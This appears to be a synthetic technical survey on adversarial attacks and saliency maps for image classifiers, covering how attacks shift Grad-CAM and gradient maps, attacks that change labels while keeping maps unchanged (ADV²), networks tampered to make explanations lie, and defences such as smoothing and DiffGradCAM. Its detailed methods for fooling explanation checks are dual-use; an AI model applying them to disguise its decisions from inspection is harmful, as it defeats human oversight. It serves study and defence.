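The average dissimilarity was 0.127 at the smallest budget and 0.251 at the largest, which correspond to SSIM values of about 0.75 and 0.50. About half of the change in the maps therefore occurred at the smallest budget, which did not reduce average accuracy. The accuracies in the table are for photographs without preprocessing, but a second set with preprocessing gave almost the same result at the smallest budget.

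Chakraborty and colleagues conclude that networks fail because the region that contributes to the decision shifts, but their results make this doubtful. Maps changed substantially while the labels stayed correct, and networks with similar changes had very different accuracies. At the largest budget, the dissimilarity was 0.292 on ResNet-50 and 0.296 on Inception-v3, but ResNet-50 recognised 70.6% of faces and Inception-v3 only 25.3%. A more direct test would compare, at the same budget, photographs whose labels changed with those whose labels did not. The study also had no random-noise control, so it is unclear how much of the change at ε = 0.01 required an adversarial perturbation.

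The saliency maps changed differently from image to image. In some, the highlighted region grew, in others it shrank, and in others the background became highlighted. Chakraborty and colleagues examined one face layer by layer and found that Inception-v3's map was nearly inverted at larger budgets. They found no way to predict how the map of a given adversarial example would change.

In June 2026, Sengupta and Anastasio measured the Pearson correlation between clean and attacked saliency maps for VGG-16 and ResNet-18 on three medical tasks. The tasks were recognising two retinal diseases in eye scans, detecting an enlarged heart in chest X-rays, and finding an artificial signal added to brain MRI images.

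They compared Grad-CAM-style methods with a map of their own, based on the Fisher information matrix of the network's predictions. This matrix measures how quickly the class probabilities change when the image changes slightly in any given direction:

$$F(x) = \sum_c P_c\,(\nabla \log P_c)(\nabla \log P_c)^\top$$

Their method finds the directions in which the probabilities change fastest and keeps only the part of the image that lies along them. On every task, the correlation between the maps of the original and attacked images was lower for this method than for any other. It was close to zero on the eye scans and X-rays.

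In a task with two classes, such as the X-rays, the matrix simplifies to $P_1P_2\,(\nabla G)(\nabla G)^\top$, where $G$ is the difference between the two logits. It has only one direction, and the map reduces to

$$\frac{(x \cdot \nabla G)}{\|\nabla G\|^2}\,\nabla G$$

The probability gradient is the gradient of the logit difference multiplied by a single number. This shrinking factor can't explain the low correlation on X-rays, because it cancels out and Pearson correlation is unaffected by overall scale anyway, so the pattern of the gradient itself must have changed.

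A low correlation between the saliency maps before and after the attack fits with the instability of pixel gradients, but it does not make the map a better or worse explanation. Sengupta and Anastasio say that it shows sensitivity to this perturbation and is not by itself evidence that a map is faithful to the network. Maps of random numbers would also have a correlation near zero. Sengupta and Anastasio's test also has no random-noise control, so it cannot distinguish sensitivity to the attack from sensitivity to any small change.

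### Maps that ignore the class

Some methods give nearly the same map before and after an attack. Bany Muhammad and Yeasin (2020), in *Eigen-CAM*, proposed one that uses neither gradients nor class scores. It takes the activations of the last convolutional layer as a table, with a row for each position and a column for each feature map, and finds the combination of feature maps that accounts for most of the activation. If $O$ is the table and $v_1$ is this combination, known as the first principal component, the heatmap is

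$$M = O\,v_1$$

Bany Muhammad and Yeasin attacked two ImageNet photographs on VGG-16 with DeepFool, which looks for the smallest perturbation that changes the label. The Grad-CAM maps changed, but the Eigen-CAM maps stayed almost identical and still fell on the object. They infer that adversarial noise mainly affects the fully connected layers at the end of the network, since Eigen-CAM uses only the convolutional layers before them.

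An unchanged Eigen-CAM map is weak evidence that the attack left the features behind the label alone, because the map shows only the first principal component of the activations. Suppose a layer has two feature maps, with activations of 10 and 1 on the object and 2 and 0 on the background. An attack raises the second feature map on the object from 1 to 2. The Eigen-CAM values go from 10.0 on the object and 2.0 on the background to 10.2 and 2.0, a change too small to see. But if the last layer gives the second feature map a weight of 5 for the target class, that class's logit rises by 5.

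Measurements of the features are also evidence against the inference. On ImageNet, Yun and colleagues found that VGG networks most often amplified a perturbation fastest in their first block, long before the fully connected layers. DeepFool's perturbations are unusually small because the attack stops at the boundary between classes. An attack that continued to high confidence would disturb the convolutional features more.

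Comparing Eigen-CAM with Grad-CAM is also not quite fair. If the Grad-CAM maps were computed for the predicted class, as is usual, they changed partly because the attack changed that class. Eigen-CAM maps don't depend on a class, so they couldn't change for this reason. They can show that the network still responds to an object after the attack, but not why it output "airliner" instead of "boxer".

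Attention rollout in vision transformers has the same limitation, because its formula also leaves out the class. But it may be less stable than Eigen-CAM, because attention weights depend exponentially on attention scores. If an attack raises one patch's score by 0.1 relative to the others, a small weight on that patch grows by about 10% in that layer, and rollout multiplies the layers' attention matrices together.

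All the measurements above come from convolutional networks, so they do not show how far attention maps in transformers move when the label is attacked. Sengupta and Anastasio name transformers as a subject for future work. Their results do not carry over to attention rollout, because rollout uses no gradients, and neither does the Eigen-CAM result, because Eigen-CAM uses no attention.

### Perturbations confined to a few pixels or a patch

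When a perturbation covers only a small part of the image, researchers can test whether the saliency map moves towards it. Kotyan and Vargas did this on CIFAR-10 with the Pixel Attack, which changes a few pixels by a large amount and needs no gradients.

The gradient map for the predicted class shifted towards the altered pixels instead of spreading out as it did under PGD. The map for the true class hardly changed, and nearly all the distortion was in the map for the target class. The Grad-CAM maps differed between classes in a similar way, but the direction of the change was less consistent. Some concentrated on an altered pixel and others shifted away from it, and sometimes the maps for two classes changed in opposite directions at the same pixel.

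That last observation also follows from the probability formula. If only two classes have much probability, one class's map must fall wherever the other's rises. Kotyan and Vargas suggest instead that the network has learned complementary features. Maps computed from the logits would distinguish between these explanations, because they can rise together for two classes.

In a vision transformer, an attacker who controls one patch could draw attention to it directly. A common model cuts an image into 196 patches and adds a class token, which makes 197 tokens. If all of them have the same score, each receives about 0.5% of the attention. Raising one patch's score by 8 gives it

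$$\frac{e^8}{e^8+196} \approx 94\%$$

of the attention in that head. If the same happened in every head of a layer, the rollout formula, which averages the attention with the identity matrix, would assign 47% of the class token's row to that patch and less than 0.02% to each of the others. The heatmap would then show one bright square.

Attention determines how much each patch contributes to the class token, but a separate part of the computation determines what it contributes. An attacker can therefore change what a patch contributes, and so push the class token towards the target label, while the patch's attention stays normal. The rollout map would not show this change. To find out whether real attacks work this way, an experiment would have to attack one patch at a time and record both the attention it receives and the label.

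Some convolutional networks learn an attention mask that multiplies the image's features before the final layers. Woods, Chen and Teuscher (2019), in *Adversarial Explanations for Understanding Image Classification Decisions and Improved Neural Network Robustness*, cite a study that tested such masks against the fast gradient sign method and found only marginal benefits. They add that an attack can succeed by exploiting a small part of the region that the mask lets through. These masks work differently from a transformer's attention, so the finding is weak evidence about rollout maps.

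### Does the perturbation lie where the map points?

Attacks that limit the number of altered pixels, or the total L2 change, have to concentrate their changes in some parts of the image, and those parts can be compared with a saliency map. An L∞ attack is poorly suited to this comparison because it tends to change every pixel by a similar amount.

One attack uses a saliency map to choose its pixels. The Jacobian-based saliency map attack dates from 2016, and Wiyatno and Xu (2018), in *Maximal Jacobian-based Saliency Map Attack*, describe it and test several variants. For a target class $t$, it gives pixel value $i$ the score

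$$-\frac{\partial P_t}{\partial x_i} \cdot \sum_{c \ne t}\frac{\partial P_c}{\partial x_i}$$

if raising the pixel raises the target's probability and lowers the total for the other classes. Otherwise the score is zero. The attack searches over pairs of pixels, adding up the gradients of the two pixels before multiplying. It sets the best pair to full brightness and starts again, until the network outputs the target or the attack runs out of steps. On a CIFAR-10 image, with 3,072 values, the first search covers about 4.7 million pairs.

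When the formula uses class probabilities, which always add up to 1, the gradients of all classes other than the target add up to $-\partial P_t/\partial x_i$. The score therefore simplifies to $(\partial P_t/\partial x_i)^2$, the square of the target's probability gradient, and the condition on the other classes is redundant. By design, the perturbation lies where the target-class gradient map is strongest.

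With logits, the two factors are separate, and the attack is much less efficient. On a CIFAR-10 network without an effective defence, Wiyatno and Xu needed to change an average of 15.5 pixels using probabilities and 42.2 using logits. Both versions always succeeded. The averages include only the target class that took the fewest steps for each image.

The logit version does worse because it treats all the non-target classes alike. Suppose brightening a pixel raises the target's logit by 2, lowers the source's by 2, and raises each of eight unlikely classes' logits by 1. The gap between target and source closes by 4, but the nine non-target logits rise by 6 in total, so the logit version gives the pixel a score of zero. The probability version gives almost no weight to the eight unlikely classes, so it ranks the pixel highly.

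A probability map compares classes, which makes it misleading for the true class but useful to an attacker, who wants to know which pixels separate the target from its strongest rival. The shrinking factor is a disadvantage for both explanation and attack. Wiyatno and Xu also attacked networks trained with defensive distillation, which makes the probabilities extremely close to 0 or 1. On CIFAR-10, the success rate of the probability version of the attack fell from 100% to 4.5%, while the logit version still succeeded every time. A saliency map computed from the probabilities of such a network would be affected by the same vanishing gradients.

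Jalwana, Akhtar and colleagues (2021), in *CAMERAS*, used a saliency map to restrict PGD instead. Their map is a sharper relative of Grad-CAM. It keeps a separate gradient for each position instead of averaging them, and combines the results from several enlarged copies of the image. They computed this map, $\Psi$, for the class the network predicted on the clean image, and then minimised

$$L(x+\delta,\,t) + 50\,\|\delta \odot (1-\Psi)\|_2$$

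where $t$ is the least likely class and $\odot$ multiplies the two pixel by pixel. The second term penalises changes to regions with low saliency and leaves the attacker free to change the most salient ones. On ResNet-50 and the full ImageNet validation set, this reduced the size of the perturbation by an average of 56.5% while keeping what they call "fooling confidence" at 99.99%.

If this figure refers to the L2 norm, equally strong changes to only 19% of the pixels would give the same reduction, since $\sqrt{0.19} \approx 0.44$. Much of a normal PGD perturbation is therefore unnecessary, and changing only the object's pixels is enough to produce even the least likely label.

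The result doesn't show that the salient regions are the best place for a perturbation, because the experiment compares the restricted attack only with ordinary PGD. PGD doesn't minimize the size of its changes within the budget, so almost any penalty on their size would shrink them. A stronger test would apply the same penalty with a reversed saliency map, or one from another photograph, and check whether the attack needed a larger perturbation.

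Woods and colleagues let the attack change any part of the image and found that the perturbation often did not match the saliency map. They reasoned that if a map reliably explained a decision, an adversarial example should mainly change the regions the map highlights. They trained a network to find lung nodules in chest X-rays and computed a minimum-norm L2 attack. In the X-ray they show, Grad-CAM highlighted the high-contrast border of the nodule, but the perturbation lay elsewhere, and they saw no correlation between the two. A second explanation method, which approximates the network with a linear model over segments of the image, did not match the perturbation either.

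Similar mismatches appeared on ImageNet photographs, where the attack raised the score of a chosen class using a fixed total amount of change to the image. On a photograph of a Cairn terrier, for example, the changes did not line up with the Grad-CAM regions. These images came from a network trained to resist attacks, so the results are not directly comparable with those for the X-ray or for the ResNet-50 in CAMERAS.

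The pixels a saliency map highlights can differ from those an attack changes most, even when the network is exactly linear. Grad-CAM's linear approximation of a highly non-linear network, which Woods and colleagues blame for the mismatch, is therefore not the only possible cause. Suppose one pixel has a value of 0.9 and a weight of 1, and another has a value of 0.05 and a weight of 3. The first contributes 0.9 to the score and the second 0.15, so a map of contributions highlights the first. An L2 attack changes pixels in proportion to their weights, so it changes the second pixel three times as much. Neither is wrong, because the map measures each pixel's contribution to the score, while the attack depends on how sensitive the score is to each pixel.

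Grad-CAM resembles the map of contributions because it multiplies activations by gradients, so it stays dark where the relevant features are absent, even though an attacker can create features there. Another reason to expect a mismatch between the map and the perturbation in a targeted attack is that the best perturbation follows the difference between the target's and the source's gradients, whereas a Grad-CAM map normally shows one class. The nodule example is therefore weak evidence that the map was wrong, but it does show that a map of the current evidence is a poor guide to where an attacker will change the image.

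### Does the choice of target change the shift?

None of these studies attacked the same photographs with several targets and compared the resulting maps. Selvaraju and colleagues used one target, and Jalwana and colleagues always used the least likely class. Chakraborty and colleagues and Sengupta and Anastasio used untargeted attacks. Kotyan and Vargas left the maps for all other classes to future work. These studies therefore provide no controlled evidence on whether an attack from "beagle" to "basset" moves a map less than an attack from "beagle" to "airliner".

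A simple model suggests that the values in the source class's map should add up to less after the attack. In this model, the linear classifier used earlier to compare similar and unrelated classes is the last layer of a network built for class activation maps, where the values in a class's map add up to its logit. The source's logit starts at 10. If the attack moves the features along the difference between the target's and the source's weights, the source's logit falls by as much as the target's rises.

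By the time the label flips, the source class's logit has fallen by half the original gap between the source and target logits. That gap was 1.34 for the similar target class and 10 for the unrelated one, so the source class's saliency map loses about 7% of its total with the similar target and half with the unrelated one. Continuing the attack past the flip reduces the map further in both cases.

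The model gives only the total, not where in the image the loss occurs. If the values fell by the same proportion everywhere, the rescaled heatmap would look the same for both targets. The heatmap shifts visibly only if the attack reduces the source's support more in some places than in others, which depends on the image and on which features the attacker can alter with small pixel changes.

When the maps before and after the attack each explain the predicted class, part of the shift comes from switching classes, and that part also depends on the target. Two dog breeds with similar classifier weights have similar maps on the same clean photograph, whereas the map for "airliner" may highlight the sky. To isolate the effect of the attack, an experimenter would have to compare maps for the same class, compute them from the logits, and stop every attack when the target class leads the next-highest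 class by the same margin.

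## Attacks that control the saliency map as well as the label

An attacker who adds a term for the saliency map to the loss can control what the map highlights. One such attack changes the map but keeps the label, for example to draw a doctor's attention to the wrong part of a correctly diagnosed scan. Another forces a chosen wrong label but keeps the map close to the original, so a user who checks the map sees nothing odd. An attacker can also alter the network itself so that it classifies as well as before but produces misleading maps.

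### Moving the map while the label stays the same

Ghorbani, Abid and Zou (2017), in *Interpretation of Neural Networks is Fragile*, used an L∞ budget and maximised the difference between the two maps:

$$\max_{\delta}\; D\big(M(x),\,M(x+\delta)\big) \quad \text{subject to} \quad \|\delta\|_\infty \le \varepsilon \;\text{ and an unchanged label}$$

They tried three versions of $D$. One lowers the scores of the pixels that were originally most important, one moves the map's centre of mass as far as possible, and one concentrates the scores in a region the attacker picked. They first rescaled each map so its scores add up to 1, because otherwise the attack could succeed by making every score larger or smaller without changing which pixels stand out.

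The attack takes 300 signed gradient steps, much like PGD. The loss does not include the label. The attacker keeps the image with the largest $D$ among those the classifier still gives the original label, so the classifier's confidence may change. In the examples Ghorbani and colleagues show, with a budget of 8/255, the highlighted area moves to parts of the photograph that a person would not consider important.

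Dombrowski, Alber and colleagues (2019), in *Explanations can be manipulated and geometry is to blame*, went further and reproduced a complete map chosen in advance. If $M^*$ is that map and $g$ is the network's output for all classes, they minimised

$$\|M(x+\delta) - M^*\|^2 + \gamma\,\|g(x+\delta) - g(x)\|^2$$

The second term, weighted by $\gamma$, keeps all the outputs close to their original values, not just the label. In one example, a photograph of a dog gets the saliency map of a photograph of a cat. In another, the map shows the text "this explanation was manipulated".

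They attacked 100 ImageNet images on VGG-16 for each of six saliency methods, including plain gradients, integrated gradients and guided backpropagation. Every image kept its label, and the median change in the output was about 0.001. They report similar results on three other networks and on CIFAR-10. They checked afterwards that the altered images closely resembled the originals, but their loss doesn't limit the size of the perturbation, so the results don't show how small a perturbation would be enough.

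### Why a small change can move a gradient map

Most convolutional networks use ReLU units, which pass positive inputs on unchanged and output zero for negative ones. As long as no unit switches on or off, each logit is a linear function of the pixels and its gradient is constant. When a unit switches, the gradient can jump even though the logit changes continuously.

A network with two pixels is enough to show the effect. Let its output be

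$$g(x) = x_2 + \max(0,\ x_1 - x_2)$$

which equals the brighter of the two pixels. For the image (0.51, 0.50), the output is 0.51 and the gradient is (1, 0), so the map highlights only the first pixel. For (0.50, 0.51), the output is still 0.51, but the gradient is (0, 1) and the map highlights only the second. Each pixel has changed by 0.01, or less than 3/255.

An attacker cannot find this change by following the gradient of the map, because that gradient is zero wherever the map is constant. Both research groups therefore replaced ReLU during the attack with softplus, a smooth curve of similar shape:

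$$\text{softplus}_\beta(z) = \frac{1}{\beta}\log\big(1+e^{\beta z}\big)$$

A large $\beta$ makes softplus almost identical to ReLU but still gives the attack a gradient to follow. The finished image was then tested on the original ReLU network.

Dombrowski and colleagues explain the problem geometrically. All images with the same output form a surface, and the gradient is perpendicular to it. An attacker who keeps the output constant moves along this surface, and the gradient turns quickly wherever the surface curves sharply. In the two-pixel example, the surface for an output of 0.51 is a line with a right-angled corner at (0.51, 0.51). The attack moves around this corner, which turns the gradient by 90 degrees.

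For softplus networks, they prove a limit on how far the gradient can turn. Let $n(x)$ be the gradient scaled to length 1, and let $x$ and $x'$ be two nearby images on the same surface. If the gradient does not get too close to zero in that neighbourhood, then

$$\|n(x) - n(x')\| \;\le\; |\lambda_{\max}|\; d(x,x') \;\le\; \beta\, C\; d(x,x')$$

Here $\lambda_{\max}$ is the sharpest curvature nearby, $C$ depends on the network's weights, and $d$ is the length of the shortest path along the surface. That path can be longer than the straight line between the images. In the example, the path is 0.02 long and the straight line is 0.014.

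The theorem does not cover attacks that change the label, because it compares only images with the same output. It also gives no guarantee for a particular network unless someone can calculate $C$, and a large $C$ would make the limit too loose to be useful.

### Smoothing the map

The limit is proportional to $\beta$, so Dombrowski and colleagues propose lowering the limit by computing the map on a copy of the network in which softplus with a small $\beta$ replaces ReLU. The original network still makes the prediction. The table shows the first pixel's gradient in the two-pixel example, where the two pixels' gradients sum to 1.

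| Activation | At (0.51, 0.50) | At (0.50, 0.51) | At (0.90, 0.10) |
|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU | 1.000 | 0.000 | 1.000 |
| Softplus, β = 100 | 0.731 | 0.269 | 1.000 |
| Softplus, β = 10 | 0.525 | 0.475 | 1.000 |
| Softplus, β = 1 | 0.502 | 0.498 | 0.690 |

With $\beta = 10$, the attack hardly changes the map. With $\beta = 1$, the map is even more stable, but it gives the second pixel 31% of the credit at (0.90, 0.10), where only the first pixel affects the original network's output. Too much smoothing therefore makes the map describe the smoothed copy instead of the classifier. They found that $\beta$ of about 1 works well on real networks, whose activations have a different scale.

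In their experiments, lowering $\beta$ brought back the original map on manipulated images for every saliency method they tried. The attacker in that test did not know about the smoothing. When they attacked the smoothed maps directly, those maps were still much harder to manipulate than unsmoothed ones.

SmoothGrad, which averages maps over noisy copies of an image, gave protection similar to that of softplus smoothing. For a network with one layer, the two methods are equivalent if SmoothGrad averages over infinitely many copies with a suitable kind of noise. Softplus smoothing needs only one forward and backward pass, whereas SmoothGrad usually needs 10 to 50.

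Another remedy is to change the classifier. *Certifiably Robust Interpretation in Deep Learning* (2019) reports that training an MNIST network on images perturbed to change its gradient maps made those maps more robust. The maps of unperturbed digits also looked better, but MNIST digits are much simpler than photographs.

### An attack that needs only outputs and maps

All these attacks compute gradients through the network. Pesce, Wei and Mengaldo (2025), in *EXIAA*, describe one that needs only the model's predictions and saliency maps and changes the image in a single step:

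1. Classify the original image and note the class with the second-highest probability.
2. From a collection of photographs of that class, take the one the model classifies most confidently, and compute its saliency map.
3. Select the pixel values with the highest positive scores in that map.
4. Blend those values into the original image at the same positions, with a small weight $\alpha$.

If the original photograph shows a dog and the second class is "cat", the altered photograph contains a faint trace of the pixels that matter most in a picture of a cat. With $\alpha = 0.03$, no pixel value can change by more than 3% of the full range, which is just under 8/255.

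Pesce and colleagues measured the total absolute change in the map as a percentage of the original map's total. Two maps with equal totals and no overlap would score 200%. These are their results on ImageNet with $\alpha = 0.03$ and the top 10% of positively scored values, compared with random noise. DeepLIFT SHAP scores pixels by comparing the network's activations with those for a set of reference images.

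| Network | Saliency method | EXIAA | Random noise |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 | Plain gradient | 48.9% | 40.1% |
| ResNet-18 | DeepLIFT SHAP | 37.6% | 35.4% |
| ViT-B16 | Plain gradient | 49.8% | 23.6% |
| ViT-B16 | DeepLIFT SHAP | 71.9% | 31.5% |

On average, the attack changed the confidence in the original class by about one percentage point. On the vision transformer, it moved the maps more than twice as far as noise did. On ResNet-18, most of the effect arose because the maps were unstable under any small change. With only the top 1% or 5% of values, noise moved the ResNet-18 DeepLIFT SHAP maps further than the attack did, although Pesce and colleagues write that their method clearly beats noise at equal $\alpha$.

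The noise also left the images slightly more similar to the originals, so the comparison somewhat favours the attack. EXIAA has a more limited aim than the attack by Dombrowski and colleagues, since it disturbs the map without controlling what appears in it. It matters in practice because an attacker can use it on a service that returns labels and maps but keeps the model's weights private.

### Changing the label while keeping the map

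Ordinary PGD usually changes the saliency map along with the label. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2018), in *Interpretable Deep Learning under Fire*, developed ADV², an attack that controls both. For a target class $t$ and a chosen map $M^*$, it solves

$$\min_{\delta}\; -\log P_t(x+\delta) + \lambda\,\|M(x+\delta) - M^*\|_2^2 \quad \text{subject to} \quad \|\delta\|_\infty \le \varepsilon$$

To hide the attack, the attacker sets $M^*$ to the map of the clean image. The first term is the usual cross-entropy loss, and $\lambda$ is the weight on the squared map distance. Suppose $\lambda$ is 0.2 and the classifier gives the target class a probability of 99% on one image, whose squared map distance is 10. The loss is $0.01 + 2 = 2.01$. Another image, with a probability of 95% and a squared map distance of 1, has a loss of $0.05 + 0.2 = 0.25$. The second image is better under the ADV² loss because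 its map is much closer to $M^*$ and its target-class probability is only slightly lower.

ADV² uses the same signed steps and projection as PGD, with a step of 1/255 and a budget of about 8/255, but needs several additions to work well. It runs ordinary PGD first, for example for 400 steps, and then adds the map term, because the search is much more efficient when it starts from an image that already has the target label. For gradient maps, it replaces the derivative of ReLU with a smooth approximation, for the same reason that the label-preserving attacks use softplus.

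Attacks on gradient maps also stall once the target class's probability reaches 1, because the cross-entropy gradient fades. Zhang and colleagues therefore aim for a probability slightly below 1, drawn at random from a range that starts at 0.95 to 1 and narrows to 0.99 to 1.

Attacking Grad-CAM doesn't require a smooth approximation. In a ReLU network, small pixel changes barely affect Grad-CAM's weights, but they do change its feature maps, so the attacker can reshape the heatmap through those. Ordinary PGD and ADV² both produced the target label on 100% of images, with average confidences of 1.0 and 0.98. The average L1 distance from the clean Grad-CAM map, measured per position on a scale from 0 to 1, was 0.22 for PGD and 0.07 for ADV², so ADV² changed the map about a third as much as PGD.

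These comparisons use the map for each image's predicted class, so part of PGD's 0.22 may be the ordinary difference between the maps of two classes. ADV² also compensates for that difference, since its map for the target class resembles the clean image's map for the source class.

Zhang and colleagues tested four other methods on 1,000 ImageNet photographs, with random target classes. Mask searches for a small region that lowers the class's probability when replaced with noise. RTS is a separate network trained to predict such regions. The table gives L1 distances for ResNet-50. In the last column, the attacker aimed for a map that highlights a patch of random shape and position.

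| Saliency method | PGD, from clean map | ADV², from clean map | ADV², from chosen patch |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain gradient | 0.10 | 0.04 | 0.10 |
| CAM | 0.22 | 0.05 | 0.04 |
| Mask | 0.28 | 0.09 | 0.15 |
| RTS | 0.22 | 0.01 | 0.07 |

ADV² reached the target label on at least 98% of images in all these tests. An attacker can therefore choose the label and the map almost independently. CAM was easy to control even when the target map was a patch unrelated to the image. The plain gradient map was harder to control, perhaps because its speckles match a solid patch poorly. The attack also worked on a classifier for seven skin diseases, where the maps of the attacked images looked the same as those of the clean images.

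Mask is harder to attack because it produces each map by solving an optimisation problem. ADV² alternates between updating an estimate of the mask and changing the image, basing each image change on what the mask would be after one or more further updates. Every 50 iterations, it recomputes the mask properly so that the estimate does not drift too far.

#### Do some maps resist the attack?

Zhang and colleagues argue that integrated gradients should resist ADV² somewhat, because changing the prediction forces the map to change. A class's integrated gradients scores add up to the model's output for that class minus its output on the baseline image. If the class's probability rises from 0 to 0.98, its scores must change by at least 0.98 in total. But spread over 150,528 pixel values, a change of 0.98 averages less than 0.00001 per value.

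The argument is even weaker for the comparison a user would see, between the source class's map before the attack and the target class's map after it. Both classes have a probability near 1 at those points, so their maps can have the same total, and the total doesn't require the maps to differ. Zhang and colleagues themselves note that the conflict doesn't rule out successful attacks.

Checking several kinds of saliency map may offer more protection than checking one. An image built to keep its gradient map unchanged had a CAM map 0.24 away from the clean one, no closer than the 0.22 under PGD. But images built against CAM also partly fooled two other methods, with distances of 0.18 for Mask and 0.13 for RTS, compared with 0.28 and 0.22 under PGD. Zhang and colleagues call this transfer low, but note that an attacker could add every map to the loss.

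They also trained a version of RTS to give different maps for clean images and their ADV² versions, and ADV² could no longer reproduce the clean maps. The MNIST defence has the opposite aim, which is to keep maps stable. Users need a map that stays the same when nothing relevant has changed but changes when an attack has altered the label.

### Altering the network instead of the image

An attacker who supplies or tampers with a network can make its saliency maps misleading without changing any image. *How to Manipulate CNNs to Make Them Lie* (Viering, Wang and colleagues, 2019) does this to Grad-CAM by adding a feature map to the last convolutional layer of VGG-16.

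In the simplest version, the extra feature map has the same large value everywhere, whatever the image shows. The next layer gives it a large weight, and a bias cancels its effect. Suppose the original score is $S = 2a$, where $a$ is a useful feature. The altered network computes

$$S = 2a + 100b - 10{,}000$$

and $b$ is always 100, so the score is still $2a$. But Grad-CAM multiplies each feature by its gradient, which gives $2a$ for the useful feature and 10,000 for the useless one. The heatmap is flat for every photograph. In a second version, the extra feature map contains a picture of a smiley, which then appears in every heatmap.

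Both altered networks classified 71.594% of ImageNet validation images correctly, compared with 71.592% for the original. Viering and colleagues attribute the difference to rounding. A user would soon notice that every photograph has the same heatmap, so the researchers also built a version whose heatmaps look random and vary with the image.

The most deceptive of the four versions gives the same heatmaps as the original network unless a photograph contains a particular smiley sticker, in which case the heatmap highlights the sticker instead. The stickers lowered both networks' accuracy slightly and by the same amount, to 69.048%. The main weakness of all four versions is that they change the network's architecture, so anyone who inspects its layers could find the extra parts.

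*Fairwashing Explanations with Off-Manifold Detergent* (2020) explains more generally why such tampering is possible. Natural images occupy only a small part of the space of possible images. A network's outputs on natural images do not determine its gradients in directions that lead away from them, so someone who trains the network can choose those gradients freely.

For example, suppose both pixels are equal in every natural two-pixel image. The functions $x_1 + x_2$, $2x_1$ and $5x_1 - 3x_2$ then give the same output on every natural image, but their gradients are (1, 1), (2, 0) and (5, −3), so their saliency maps differ.

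### Maps of logit differences

The third and fourth networks by Viering and colleagues exploit a weakness of any map built on a single logit. They add the same small amount, $r$, to every logit, which leaves every probability unchanged. But the gradient of $S_c + r$ is $\nabla S_c + \nabla r$, and the attacker can make $\nabla r$ as large as necessary while keeping $r$ small. The networks use a sawtooth function for $r$ that repeatedly rises from 0 to 0.01 with a slope of 100, then drops back to 0. That slope is steep enough for the extra feature map to dominate the heatmap.

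Piland, Sweet and Czajka (2025), in *DiffGradCAM*, propose computing Grad-CAM from the difference between a class's logit and a summary of the other logits. Their preferred version subtracts the average of the others:

$$\Delta_c = S_c - \frac{1}{C-1}\sum_{k \ne c} S_k$$

where $C$ is the number of classes. Any amount added to all the logits cancels in $\Delta_c$, and so does its gradient. On ordinary networks, this version gives almost the same maps as Grad-CAM. A likely reason is the one that Weng and colleagues gave for logit calibration, that the weights of all the classes nearly cancel when added up. The average of the other 999 logits then has almost no gradient of its own.

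To test the method, Piland and colleagues created a fooling benchmark called SHAM. They fine-tuned four ImageNet networks for one epoch to produce heatmaps that highlight the image's edges, whatever the image shows. They then compared each network's maps before and after fine-tuning on 5,000 images. The table gives the mean squared difference, so lower values mean the maps changed less. Grad-CAM++ is a variant of Grad-CAM that weights each position separately.

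| Saliency method | DenseNet-121 | ResNet-50 | Inception-v3 | ConvNeXt-Tiny |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grad-CAM | 0.102 | 0.232 | 0.255 | 0.111 |
| DiffGradCAM, average of others | 0.046 | 0.057 | 0.040 | 0.115 |
| DiffGradCAM, highest other logit | 0.120 | 0.091 | 0.124 | 0.086 |
| Eigen-CAM | 0.072 | 0.068 | 0.051 | 0.173 |
| Grad-CAM++ | 0.030 | 0.063 | 0.035 | 0.148 |
| DiffGradCAM++, average of others | 0.028 | 0.052 | 0.036 | 0.144 |

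Subtracting the average reduced the change by more than half on three networks but did not help on ConvNeXt. The paper's claim that its method is "not susceptible to passive fooling", meaning this kind of fine-tuning, is therefore too strong. Grad-CAM++, an existing method, did about as well as the new one on most networks, and subtracting the average from it helped only slightly.

The theory explains only part of these results. Subtracting the highest other logit also cancels any amount added equally to all the logits, yet on DenseNet the maps made this way changed more than ordinary Grad-CAM maps did. Either the fine-tuning did more than add a common amount, or the class with the highest other logit changed. Using logit differences would not generally prevent the flat or smiley heatmaps either, because the extra feature map in those networks feeds into a layer that affects each class differently.

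Piland and colleagues tested every method on the same fine-tuned networks, so their results do not show how DiffGradCAM would perform against an attacker who trained a network specifically to fool it. They also altered only the networks, not the images, so it is still unknown whether DiffGradCAM would help against ADV², which alters the image to change the logit differences and produce the target label.

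### Is the map wrong, or the model unstable?

Researchers disagree about why these attacks work, and the right explanation depends on the saliency method and the attack. Zhang and colleagues attribute the attacks' success to a gap between the classifier and its explanation, which arises because each saliency method captures only one aspect of what the network does. Dombrowski and colleagues identify the curvature of the network's output as an important cause. Sarpong and Commey trace such failures to assumptions that underlie saliency methods but are rarely stated.

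For plain gradient maps, the attacks on images mostly show that the network's gradient is unstable. In the two-pixel example, both maps are correct, since the brighter pixel alone determines how the output responds to a very small change. The darker pixel is still relevant, because brightening it by just 0.02 would change the output. A gradient map can therefore be faithful to the network and still be a poor guide to which parts of a photograph the prediction relies on.

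Apart from rounding, the altered networks give the same logits as the original for every possible image, so their pixel gradients are also identical and only the Grad-CAM maps differ. Unstable gradients therefore cannot have caused the flat and smiley heatmaps. Sundararajan and colleagues require a saliency method to give the same explanation for networks that always give the same outputs, and Grad-CAM fails this requirement. Viering and colleagues still consider Grad-CAM useful for normally trained networks, but warn that ordinary training might produce a network with the same problem by accident.

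ADV² is harder to interpret because a map can be accurate even if it stays the same while the label changes from "dog" to "ostrich". A CAM map divides the class's logit exactly among the positions in the last feature maps. If ADV² creates the evidence for "ostrich" at the positions where the evidence for "dog" used to be, the new map correctly shows where that evidence is, but not that it comes from a perturbation instead of an ostrich.

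Covering parts of the manipulated image could help distinguish these explanations. Suppose an attack moves the map's highlighted region from a dog to the grass without changing the label. If covering the dog still lowers the "dog" score much more than covering the grass does, the network still relies on the dog and the new map is misleading. If covering the grass now lowers the score more, the perturbation has changed what the network relies on, and the new map correctly reflects that change.

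## What adversarial training does to targeted attacks and to saliency maps

Adversarial training changes a classifier's weights so that small perturbations affect its output less. The classifier's saliency maps also change, although the training objective doesn't include them.

### The objective and the training loop

Ordinary training looks for weights $\theta$ that make the average loss on the training images small. Adversarial training replaces each image $x$, with correct label $y$, by the worst version of it within the perturbation budget:

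$$\min_\theta\; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\Big[\max_{\|\delta\|_\infty \le \varepsilon} L(x+\delta,\,y;\,\theta)\Big]$$

The inner maximisation is an untargeted attack, and the outer minimisation trains the network against it. Nobody can solve the inner problem exactly for a deep network, so PGD approximates it. For each batch of training images, the loop does the following:

1. Add random noise within the budget to each image.
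2. Run several PGD steps that raise the loss for the correct label.
3. Compute the loss on the resulting adversarial images, still with their correct labels.
4. Update the weights to lower that loss.

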